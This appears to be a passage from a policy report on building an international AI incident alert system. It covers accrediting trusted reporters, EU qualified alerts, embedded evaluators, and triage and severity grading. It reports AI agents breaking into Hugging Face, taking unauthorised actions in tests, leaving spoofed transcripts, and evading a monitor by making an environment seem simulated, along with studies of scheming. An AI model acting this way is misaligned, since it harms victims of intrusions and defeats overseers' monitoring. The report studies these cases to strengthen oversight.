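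### Five properties to test

Five properties matter, and an office can check each of them:

- **Access to evidence.** The reporter can see the model, the usage records or the damage that its alerts would be about. The office can ask for the contract or law that provides the access.
- **Competence.** The reporter can tell a real danger from a badly run test. The office can set it past cases with known outcomes.
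- **Independence.** The reporter does not gain or lose money, access or political favour depending on what it reports.
- **A record of accurate reports.** Its past warnings were mostly justified, and it did not miss much that it should have seen.
- **Accountability.** The reporter loses something if it sends a careless or dishonest alert.

The record is the hardest to measure because serious dangers are rare, and a reporter can keep a perfect record by sending only alerts it is sure of, which may arrive too late. An office can reduce this problem by asking for a probability with every report. If a reporter gives ten unrelated warnings a 30% chance each of being real, about three should turn out to be real. If those estimates were sound, there would be about a 3% chance that all ten were false alarms (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03), so ten reports can be enough to identify a reporter who exaggerates. Minor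 reports and exercises should count too, because waiting for ten emergencies would take too long.

### Comparing the candidates

| Candidate | Access to evidence | Competence | Independence | Record | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | The best, including unreleased models and usage logs | High on their own models | None where their own products are concerned | Several disclosures in 2026, often weeks late | Regulators, courts and customers |
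| AI security institutes | Good, but mostly by agreement with developers | High | Independent of developers, but not of their governments | Short | Ministers and parliaments |
| Independent evaluators | Whatever the developer allows | High in a few fields | Partial, since they need the developer's cooperation | Published reviews | Mainly their reputation |
| Cloud providers | Customers' identities and network traffic, but seldom what a model is asked | High in security, lower on model behaviour | Low | Little public record on AI | Contracts and security law |
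| Cyber and biosecurity agencies | Attacks and outbreaks, but seldom the models | High in their own field | Independent of developers, but some have secrets to protect | Long in their own field | Legal mandates |
| Academic researchers | Public models and open weights | High but uneven | Usually good, though some take company money | Published work that others can check | Criticism from other researchers |
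| Organisations that use AI | Failures in real use | They know the effects better than the cause | Fairly good, though they may fear embarrassment | Almost none | Regulators of their own sector |

No candidate is strong in every area, so an office should trust each one only for the claims it can support. A biosecurity agency can judge whether a model's laboratory instructions would work, which most AI testers cannot. A cloud provider can see that a customer's machines have started attacking other networks. But Microsoft, Amazon and Google have all invested in developers whose models they host, so their silence about those developers is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

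Governments have their own interests too. If a US institute raised an alert about a Chinese model, officials in Beijing might take it for trade policy, and US officials are just as likely to see a Chinese alert about a US model that way. Such an alert would be more believable if a second institute, in a country with less at stake, confirmed it.

There are also few independent evaluators to choose from. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed only six outside evaluators of large-scale AI risks, though their list was not exhaustive. They also observed that those working with the leading laboratories seemed to study only extreme risks and neglect other threats to society. The field has more money now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, raised about $71 million in commitments in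 six months, according to its *Updates*. But METR began as a team at one of the six organisations, and it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. If its methods miss a risk, the outside checks on both companies may miss it too.

### Why the best-placed reporters have the least reason to report

Developers see most of the early signs of danger but have the least reason to report them. This mismatch, called detection asymmetry, is the main difficulty in choosing who can raise alerts in an AI alert system.

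Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also do harm while only the company's staff are using it. And many risks depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, an outsider with ordinary customer access can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

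For example, Anthropic's biological safeguards had a gap that no government or researcher could have found by testing the public model. The company uses automatic filters, called classifiers, to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. For about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters did work in the public model. The public learned of the gap on 14 August 2026, when Anthropic disclosed it in a report on its own risks.

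A company can have a financial incentive to stay silent about a problem. Suppose, as a simplified example, that reporting the problem would cost $10 million in delays, and that hiding it would cost $100 million if anybody found out. Silence is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%. Reporting can become the cheaper choice if the fine is larger, discovery is more likely, or reporting costs less, for example because the recipient keeps the report confidential.

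Developers do report some problems, as Anthropic's disclosure shows. They may care about the danger, want a reputation for candour or expect an employee to talk. But they choose when to report and how to word it. An office should weigh their statements according to whom they help. A developer that raises an alarm about its own model is fairly believable, because it is acting against its own interests. Its assurances that its model is safe and its warnings about a competitor's model both need checking.

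### The EU's qualified alert

The EU has given outside experts a formal right to raise an alarm through its scientific panel, which can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground covers models that are not subject to the stricter rules, for example because their developers used too little computation to trigger them automatically.

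The alert must give reasons and contain at least a contact point at the company, a description of the facts, and anything else the panel considers relevant, including information it has gathered itself. The panel does not have to state how urgent the danger is, how confident it is, or what the Commission should do, though all of this would be useful to an official reading the alert.

At least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert before the panel can send it, according to the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. The panel can have up to 60 members, so a full panel would need 31 votes, and not voting would have the same effect as voting no. The preamble, also reproduced by Springlex (2025), justifies the vote on the grounds that an alert could have consequences for a company. It also states that the AI Office should provide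 a secure interface for sending alerts and evidence.

Such a vote is a reasonable safeguard before an investigation but a poor way to send an urgent warning. The panel may add its own more detailed procedures, which could let a small duty group send a confidential first notice while the full panel considers a formal alert. In May 2026, WHO's Director-General similarly declared the Ebola emergency before the committee met.

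After an alert, the Commission may use its powers to assess the matter, once it has informed the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where the member states are represented. It can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, require the company to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Article 90 does not oblige the Commission to act and sets no deadline. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163*, from the Act's preamble, is more definite and describes alerts that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations".

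The panel does not appear to have publicly issued a qualified alert so far. It is competent and independent but has limited access to companies' information, although it can ask the Commission to demand it.

### Trusted flaggers

Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, has a more complete accreditation system, but for reporting illegal online content. Under Article 22, national regulators can name organisations as "trusted flaggers" of content such as child abuse images, counterfeit goods or unlawful threats. Online platforms still decide what to do about each notice, but they must give priority to notices from trusted flaggers and decide on them without undue delay.

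An applicant must show that it has expertise in detecting illegal content, is independent of the platforms, and works diligently, accurately and objectively. Only organisations, not individuals, can become trusted flaggers. At least once a year, a trusted flagger must publish a report on how many notices it sent, to which companies, about what kinds of content and with what result. The report must also explain how the flagger protects its independence.

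A platform that receives many inaccurate or poorly supported notices from a trusted flagger can complain to the regulator. If the regulator finds good reason to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status during the investigation. It can revoke the status after hearing the organisation's side.

The Act has applied in full since February 2024, and by the end of 2025 regulators had named several dozen trusted flaggers, including child-protection hotlines, consumer groups and anti-piracy organisations. Trusted flaggers aren't paid for the work, which makes the status less attractive to small organisations. When Germany's regulator approved its first trusted flagger, a reporting centre for online hate called REspect!, in October 2024, some politicians and commentators called the decision censorship. The regulator answered that flaggers can't delete anything and that courts make the final decision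 on what is illegal.

Much of this would carry over to AI alerts, including the public criteria, the yearly reports and the separation between the body that warns and the body that decides. Two features need changing. The first is suspension during an investigation. If the regulator were too ready to investigate, a developer could get an evaluator suspended at the worst moment by complaining about it. The second is that flaggers are punished for bad notices but not for failing to report. An AI evaluator that withholds a serious finding may do far more damage than a flagger that overlooks a counterfeit handbag.

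### Evaluators inside the companies

In late 2026, two developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. This addresses the lack of access more directly than either law. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed in September that every frontier company give "employee-like access" to a team whose duties would include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. The team has six members, who use company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

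*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive information, but METR may disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consultancy, which both have less access than METR and narrower rights to publish.

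OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safety controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

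OpenAI's arrangement is narrower than what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts it with Altman's earlier offer of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but sees a retreat from the pledge. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December, Apollo Research was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that this might leave it unable to tell whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo Research could say so because it had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Every trusted reporter should have that right, because without it readers may not be able to tell how much access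 an evaluator had before it published a reassuring finding.

Neither company appears to have stated publicly whether its evaluators may warn a government directly, and Amodei's proposal does not specify who would receive the incident reports. For an alert system, these questions matter more than the rules on publication. A company can reasonably ask for two weeks to remove trade secrets from a public report, but an evaluator who finds an AI agent breaking into a power company should be able to call the national contact point that day. The contracts could allow this and still let the company redact the public report.

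Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it, and has close social ties to the company. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties would probably have to decline the audit. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those supervisors.

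The criticism is right that METR lacks authority, but reporting a risk takes less authority than supervising a company. METR can warn someone with the power to stop Anthropic without having that power itself. Its dependence on the company is a more serious problem, because fear of losing access could make an evaluator hesitate to raise the most important alert. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which describes a pilot with four developers, acknowledges that the organisation's need for good relations with companies shaped the design of the pilot and some of its judgement calls. A law that guaranteed access would remove most of that pressure.

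### What METR could and could not judge

Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show how much an outsider's conclusions depend on access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

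With the internal report alone, METR could judge whether the evidence supported the conclusion. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It gave less credit to the safeguards or the training, and thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made METR think less of the company's monitoring, so readers of that version would have been too optimistic.

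METR could not establish that the internal report was complete, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. An outsider who reads only what a company wrote can find weak arguments in it but will probably miss a danger the company overlooked.

On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI systems that automate AI research. This time METR had extensive access to internal data. The review again agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed their early-warning threshold. Alert systems exist to pass on this kind of precursor signal, and it became public almost four months after 15 July.

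The public cannot check this conclusion well. METR's companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation. The October review had no redactions, but it had little access, unlike the November work.

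In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much evidence as they can, partly so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies they evaluate. If evaluators give only a verdict, companies can hire lenient ones without anyone noticing. This argument is strong for published reviews, but publishing the evidence behind an urgent alert may itself be dangerous. For urgent alerts, the office that accredits reporters could inspect the full evidence later, in private, and publish its opinion of how well the reporter had done.

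### Singapore's proposal for reports from users

Embedded evaluators see what happens inside a company but not what its models do in a hospital or a bank. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a pilot in which governments, businesses and other users of AI would report serious failures and near misses across borders. He presented the plan at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Finland and Norway (EconoTimes, *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports*, 2026).

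Participants would first agree on incident categories and which details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, test the process, and decide whether a larger version was workable. Taking part would be voluntary, and a small group of countries could start without the rest. Reports could cover events that no law requires anyone to report. Finland and Norway announced expert talks after the meeting but gave no timetable, and they did not say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

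Wong pointed to aviation, where reports of incidents and near misses have helped raise safety standards. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody passed the warning to TWA. About six weeks later, in December, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA opened its confidential reporting system for pilots and air traffic controllers in 1976. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules also require investigators to examine serious near misses without assigning blame.

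The pilots in that story used the aircraft and the airport, and they noticed a problem that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had seen. Near misses are common enough to reveal a fault before it kills anyone. Hugging Face was in a similar position when it detected intruders that OpenAI had not yet recognised as its own agents.

A pilot usually knows that the aircraft came too close to the ground, but AI users may not know what caused an incident. A bank, for example, may not know whether a strange transaction came from a model, a hacker or an employee's mistake. User reports will therefore often be incomplete, and many will suit later study better than an immediate alert. They can still be very useful to a developer or an institute that has the rest of the evidence. Wong's plan has no way to make anyone report, so its success will depend on whether companies trust the recipients with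 embarrassing information.

### A workable accreditation procedure

An accreditation procedure could combine the best parts of these arrangements. An applicant would first name the kinds of danger it wants to report, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, and the evidence it can see. The office would accredit it only for those dangers and that kind of evidence. Applicants would not need expertise in other areas, so a water utility would not have to know how to test a model.

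The entry test would use perhaps twenty past cases with the outcomes removed, including some false alarms and some faulty evaluations. The applicant would have a few hours to sort them, give a probability for each and write a first notice for the worst. The office would also call the applicant's duty number at night, without warning. The test would be cheap to run and would measure the skills an alert requires better than a list of publications would.

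Applicants that handle secret information would need to show that they can protect it. METR (2026) describes its own six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest levels, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, but METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An incident like that should not exclude an applicant that reports and fixes it, because excluding it would encourage others to hide their breaches.

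Rules on conflicts of interest could start from existing practices. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts large amounts of free model use, which it discloses. An accredited body should publish all such benefits, along with any product it offers to the companies it examines. Apollo Research, for example, has its own monitoring software. Staff should stay away from cases that involve a former employer, a partner or a housemate. Where a conflict is unavoidable, as it always is for a developer reporting on a rival, a second reporter without the conflict should confirm the alert before the office treats it as trusted.

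Each reporter would publish yearly figures on the alerts it had sent and how they turned out, leaving out dangerous details. Accreditation would expire after two or three years unless the reporter passed a new test.

The office should remove a reporter that repeatedly sends unsupported alerts, hides a conflict of interest, leaks confidential evidence or knowingly withholds a serious danger. An honest alert that turns out to be wrong should not count against the reporter if the evidence was reasonable at the time. A developer's complaint should not automatically suspend a reporter. A small panel with no ties to either side would first decide whether there was a case to answer, and the reporter could appeal. Until the panel decided, the office would still read the reporter's alerts at once but would ask for a second opinion on them.

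### Keeping the door open to everyone else

Critics can reasonably object that any list of trusted reporters silences the people who are not on it. Established organisations tend to know one another and share assumptions, and the people who write the entry test may prefer applicants who think as they do. During the UK institute's test in July 2026, a member of the public who would not have been on anyone's list spotted the malicious code before the institute's own staff did, and ProMED's first report on SARS began with a reader's question.

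The office should read every report and use the list of trusted sources only to decide how quickly to respond. The Digital Services Act already works this way: anyone may notify a platform of illegal content, and notices from trusted flaggers get priority. An AI alert office could accept reports from anyone through a short public form, including anonymous reports from employees, who would also need legal protection. An outsider with strong evidence could ask an accredited body to check it and submit an alert in that body's own name. The EU's scientific panel could already do this, because it may base a qualified alert on information it has gathered itself.

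Accepting reports from the public is of little use if nobody reads them, so the office should promise to sort every public report within a fixed time, perhaps a day. It should move any report of stolen model weights, an active attack or a loss of control into the urgent queue, whoever sent it. Each year, it should recheck a random sample of the public reports it rejected and publish how many were right. If outsiders are right about as often as accredited reporters, the office should change its entry test.

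## Checking and grading an alert

Even a trusted reporter can be wrong, and an impostor can send an alert in that reporter's name. The office that receives an alert must quickly judge whether it is genuine and how serious the danger is, usually before anyone has all the facts.

### The first hours

The duty officer could work through six steps:

1. **Confirm the sender.** Call back on the number in the office's own register, not one given in the message.
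2. **Secure the evidence.** Save the original message, and ask the developer, the victim and any cloud company to keep their logs.
3. **Check for duplicates.** Find out whether the office already knows about the event.
4. **Seek corroboration.** Ask someone who has separate evidence.
5. **Assign a provisional grade.** Record how bad the danger would be and how likely it is to be real.
6. **Set a time for review.** Name the person who will look at the alert again, and the hour.

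If an attack is under way, the officer should grade the alert within minutes of confirming the sender and complete the other steps afterwards.

Stopping an attack can destroy the evidence of it. During the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents stored files in an account on an outside company's platform. OpenAI preserved those files during its clean-up, and its staff found Hugging Face credentials among them, which helped to show that the two companies were investigating the same intrusion.

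Sorting gets harder when reports come from the public. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched five months of posts on X for evidence of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that nobody had given them. They collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap AI model, told to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6% of them. A stronger model, told to be conservative, gave each of the remaining 183,420 posts a score out of 9, and only 895 scored 5 or more. The researchers then removed duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording, comparing posts about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and checking 14 widely shared cases by hand, which left 698 incidents.

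An alert office could copy this design, with a lenient first pass and a strict second one, but it should be careful with the scores. On 52 test posts, two human experts reached an agreement of 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The best model's agreement with their joint view was 0.77, but the researchers chose it from nine models using the same posts, so that figure is probably slightly too high. A high score also shows only that a post is plausible, and in most cases nobody had contacted the person who wrote it.

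### Corroborating different kinds of signal

If a reporter says that a model can do something dangerous, a second team should try to reproduce the result. That team needs the exact version of the model, the settings and the prompts. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* proposes giving a government agency the legal right to this kind of access, including some access to the model's internals.

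One failed attempt to reproduce a result proves little, because AI agents behave differently from run to run. According to AISI's figures, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of its 43 runs in the UK institute's July test. If every run carried the same risk, a second team that repeated the test five times would have about a 31% chance of seeing no unauthorised actions. It would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. The number needed might be higher, because the original runs influenced one another when some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

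Making a dangerous test safe to repeat also changes the test. Anthropic built a simulated copy of one of its incidents. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is unsure what they would do on the real internet.

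Logs can show what an agent did, provided they are genuine. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the Hugging Face incident for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Investigators should therefore compare transcripts with records that the agent could not alter, such as the victim's logs. They should not rely on a model's written reasoning either. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning made the environment look simulated.

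An alert office should have an open-weight AI model ready to run on its own computers, because the safeguards on commercial models may block requests to analyze attack logs. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first tried commercial models on its record of an attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours a job that would usually take days.

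When a developer suspects that its model has broken into another company, the quickest check is to compare evidence with the victim. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These details were hard to explain by coincidence. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. A clearinghouse that collected such details from victims and asked developers about them might therefore have made the connection up to four days earlier.

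A victim's silence is weak evidence that no incident occurred. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither of the two affected organisations the company had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic looked for those incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed its own on 21 July. It started reviewing its records two days later and found three cases within a day. An alert office could ask every developer on the first morning whether it has had similar incidents, but should treat a "no" as provisional. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a fourth incident because it left out some transcripts from runs with internet access. The company found that incident in August while gathering records for METR.

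Some dangers don't show up in any developer's data. Gomez and colleagues note that intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns among their ten cases, and that developers would not have seen the pattern even if they had shared their data perfectly.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an office receives 400 signals a year, 8 of which are real emergencies. A check catches 90% of the real emergencies and wrongly flags 5% of the other signals. A second, independent check is equally accurate. These numbers are invented for illustration.

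| Rule for sending an alert | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything | 8 | 392 | 2% | 0 |
| One check | 7.2 | 19.6 | 27% | 0.8 |
| Both checks must agree | 6.5 | 1.0 | 87% | 1.5 |
| Either check is enough | 7.9 | 38.2 | 17% | 0.1 |

With one check, the office sends about 27 alerts, and nearly three-quarters of them are false. The check is fairly accurate, but it produces mostly false alerts because it is applied to 392 harmless signals and only 8 emergencies. Requiring a second check raises the share of real alerts to 87%, but nearly doubles missed emergencies, from 0.8 to 1.5 a year.

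The office can get most of the benefit of both rules by sending a provisional alert after the first check and upgrading it after the second. It should also monitor the signals that pass the first check but fail the second. There would be about 19 of these a year, and almost 4% of them would be real, roughly twice the share among unchecked signals.

A real office might have to sort far more signals. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) describes over 300 reports in July of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June. If harmless signals doubled while emergencies stayed constant, only about 16% of the alerts that passed one check would be real.

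The 87% figure also depends on the two checks making mistakes independently. Suppose that half of the 19.6 false alerts came from a fault in the developer's data. A second reporter using the same data, however respected, would repeat all of those errors and add little evidence, so the share of real alerts would rise only to about 39%.

A reporter's evidence is often partly its own and partly from others. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it used its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, along with material from Anthropic, including passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. If METR confirmed an alert from Anthropic, the office should count METR's measurements, but not Anthropic's answers, as separate evidence. Reporters should therefore give the source of each piece of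 evidence.

Separate checkers can also make the same mistake. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), three frontier models graded the severity of AI agents' actions. Each gave the correct grade more than 85% of the time, and they agreed closely with one another. But when a later step in an attack made an earlier one worse, all three graded the attack two levels too low every time. An office that used a panel of AI models for triage could therefore get a unanimous but wrong grade for escalating attacks.

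Combining different kinds of sources can reduce false alarms. *Using digital traces to build prospective and real-time county-level early warning systems* tested ways to predict COVID-19 outbreaks in US counties. Warnings based on a single internet search term produced 374 or 479 false alarms, depending on the term, while a method that combined several sources produced 110.

### Where severity scales fail

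*A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for assessing how severe an AI incident is. The published scales measure different things, and most suit a database better than an alert.

One family of grading scales measures harm. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) used an AI model to rate cases from the AI Incident Database in ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and damage to democratic norms. The scale in the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* runs from 1 for negligible harm to 5 for catastrophic harm. A related version in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reserves level 5 in the physical category for more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence.

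Because the top level is set so high, ordinary incidents cluster in the lowest levels. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied another harm scale to incidents with self-driving vehicles and rated 96% of them negligible or minor, which made the scale almost useless for telling them apart. The model's ratings are also imprecise. Mylius's spot checks suggested that they differed from a human's by one or two points in about a fifth of incidents, and more often for harms that are hard to count. On a five-point scale, a difference of that size could determine whether an incident triggers an alert or is only recorded.

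Averaging severity levels can also mislead. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) points out that the levels are ordered but not necessarily evenly spaced. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Diffuse harms are harder to grade. The Grok images and the psychological harm to chatbot users each reached level 3 in several categories, but Gomez and colleagues' scale had no rule for combining them, and its descriptions did not fit distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Adding up the scores would be unsound, since Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy equals a 3 for physical harm. A simpler rule would send any case with level 3 in three or more categories to a human panel. Gomez and colleagues also suggest raising the grade when the victims are especially vulnerable, such as children or people with psychosis.

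Grading alerts by harm also gives low grades to warnings that arrive before serious harm occurs. The coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer did limited damage, but Shaffer Shane and colleagues gave the incident 8 out of 9, the highest score of the 698 incidents in their data, because they were scoring evidence of scheming.

Other scales grade what the AI system did. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases on how far an agent exceeded its task and how much it deceived people. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An incident can be graded this way even if it caused no harm. However, METR relied mostly on public reports, some with very little detail, and can't rule out much worse incidents that nobody disclosed.

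*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), presents a scale that runs from 0, normal operation, to 5, a fundamental breakdown of control. IST borrowed the method for the scale from intelligence agencies. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), it placed the summer's OpenAI, Anthropic and UK incidents at level 2 because they had reached real systems and showed several signs of the same problem. IST considered the UK case the most worrying but rated it no higher than the others.

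An alert needs a grade that helps the recipient decide what to do. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) adapts a US military safety standard in which each of four levels comes with a response, from halting the automated process at once to handling the fault automatically. An international office could do the same with levels such as "for information", "check your systems", "restrict access" and "emergency".

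Confidence should have its own grade, because a catastrophic danger with weak evidence calls for different action from a moderate danger with strong evidence. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) rates evidence as high if the researchers read the primary report, medium if they read only part of it or relied on quotations, and low if they had only press or blog coverage. A second reading, done without seeing the first answers, then tests the results. The scale is quick to apply, but it measures closeness to the source, so a developer's misleading report about itself would still rate high. The office therefore also has to consider who benefits.

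### One alarm or several, and who decides

A single declaration of an international emergency draws attention and is hard to misunderstand, but officials will tend to wait if their only other choice is silence. Several levels (four are probably enough) let an office start low and move up as evidence arrives. They also create more boundaries to argue about, and a precise final grade may come too late to help, as it did with the nuclear scale at Fukushima.

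A technical secretariat of permanent expert staff can decide within an hour, even at night, but may lack the authority to recommend something very expensive. An expert committee has more authority and can catch the staff's mistakes, but it takes time to convene and may split, as WHO's Emergency Committee did in January 2020. A political body can commit governments to act, but its members would be voting on alerts about their own companies and their rivals'.

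Who decides on an alert could depend on how disruptive the alert would be. The secretariat would issue lower-grade alerts on its own. Its head could declare an emergency after calling two or three experts on duty, and the full committee would confirm or withdraw the declaration within 48 hours. Governments would decide how to respond but would have no vote on whether the evidence was sound.

### What repeated false alarms do

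Researchers call the loss of trust after repeated false alarms the cry-wolf effect. Studies of people at work mostly support it. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything, and cites experiments in which operators then responded to alarms more slowly or less often. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, warnings that were right 80% of the time helped people spot road hazards about 0.4 seconds sooner when the only errors were in timing. The warnings did not help when the errors included false alarms, but the frequency of hazards also varied in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference.

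Evidence from natural disasters is more mixed on whether false alarms make people less responsive to later warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021) cites weather studies that found hardly any such effect and others that call it a myth. It also cites evidence that people's impression of how often warnings fail does not follow the actual rate. In a flood survey for *VigiFlood* (2020), about 18% of respondents said they became less vigilant after an apparent false alert, while 59% said they were always vigilant. Many respondents had recently lived through a flood, so they were probably more careful than most people.

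An officer who handles AI alerts every week is more like a control-room operator than like someone who gets a flood warning once a year. The effect is therefore a concern for an AI alert system, though nobody has measured it in one.

Its size depends partly on how the office words and directs its alerts. The flood alerts covered whole administrative departments, so people in dry towns saw a false alarm even when the river had flooded a nearby town. An AI alert that names the affected model and type of system would avoid some of this problem. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people are most likely to stop complying with warnings when they take them as yes-or-no predictions, and that openness about uncertainty can preserve trust. *Effectiveness of wireless emergency alerts for social distancing against COVID-19 in Korea* recommends explaining a false alarm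 afterwards. Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, used a game-theory model to show the benefits of announcing drills in advance and detecting threats more accurately.

Failing to warn can also damage trust. The research on eruptions describes a Caribbean evacuation in 1976–77 that observers later judged justified, although the volcano did not erupt as feared. By contrast, it reports that failures to warn at Nevado del Ruiz in Colombia and Ontake in Japan drew lasting criticism.

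### Sending an alert before anyone has verified it

Whether a recipient should act on an uncertain alert depends on the cost of acting. *From El Niño forecasts to proportionate public health action* argues that cheap steps, such as checking that laboratories are ready, can tolerate many more false alarms than expensive ones. In the invented pump case, suppose an attack would cost a water utility $5 million. If the utility could prevent the attack by switching to manual control for $100,000, it should do so when the chance of an attack is above 2%. If it would have to shut down, at a cost of $2 million, it should wait until the chance is above 40%. When an alert has a 27% chance of being real, the first utility should therefore switch to manual control, while the second can prepare as the office completes another check.

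*The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* reaches a similar conclusion. A warning is worth having only if acting on it causes a smaller loss than the damage it prevents, so missed alerts must harm users more than false ones. The researchers expect most users to do best with an alert threshold well below the level of shaking at which damage begins.

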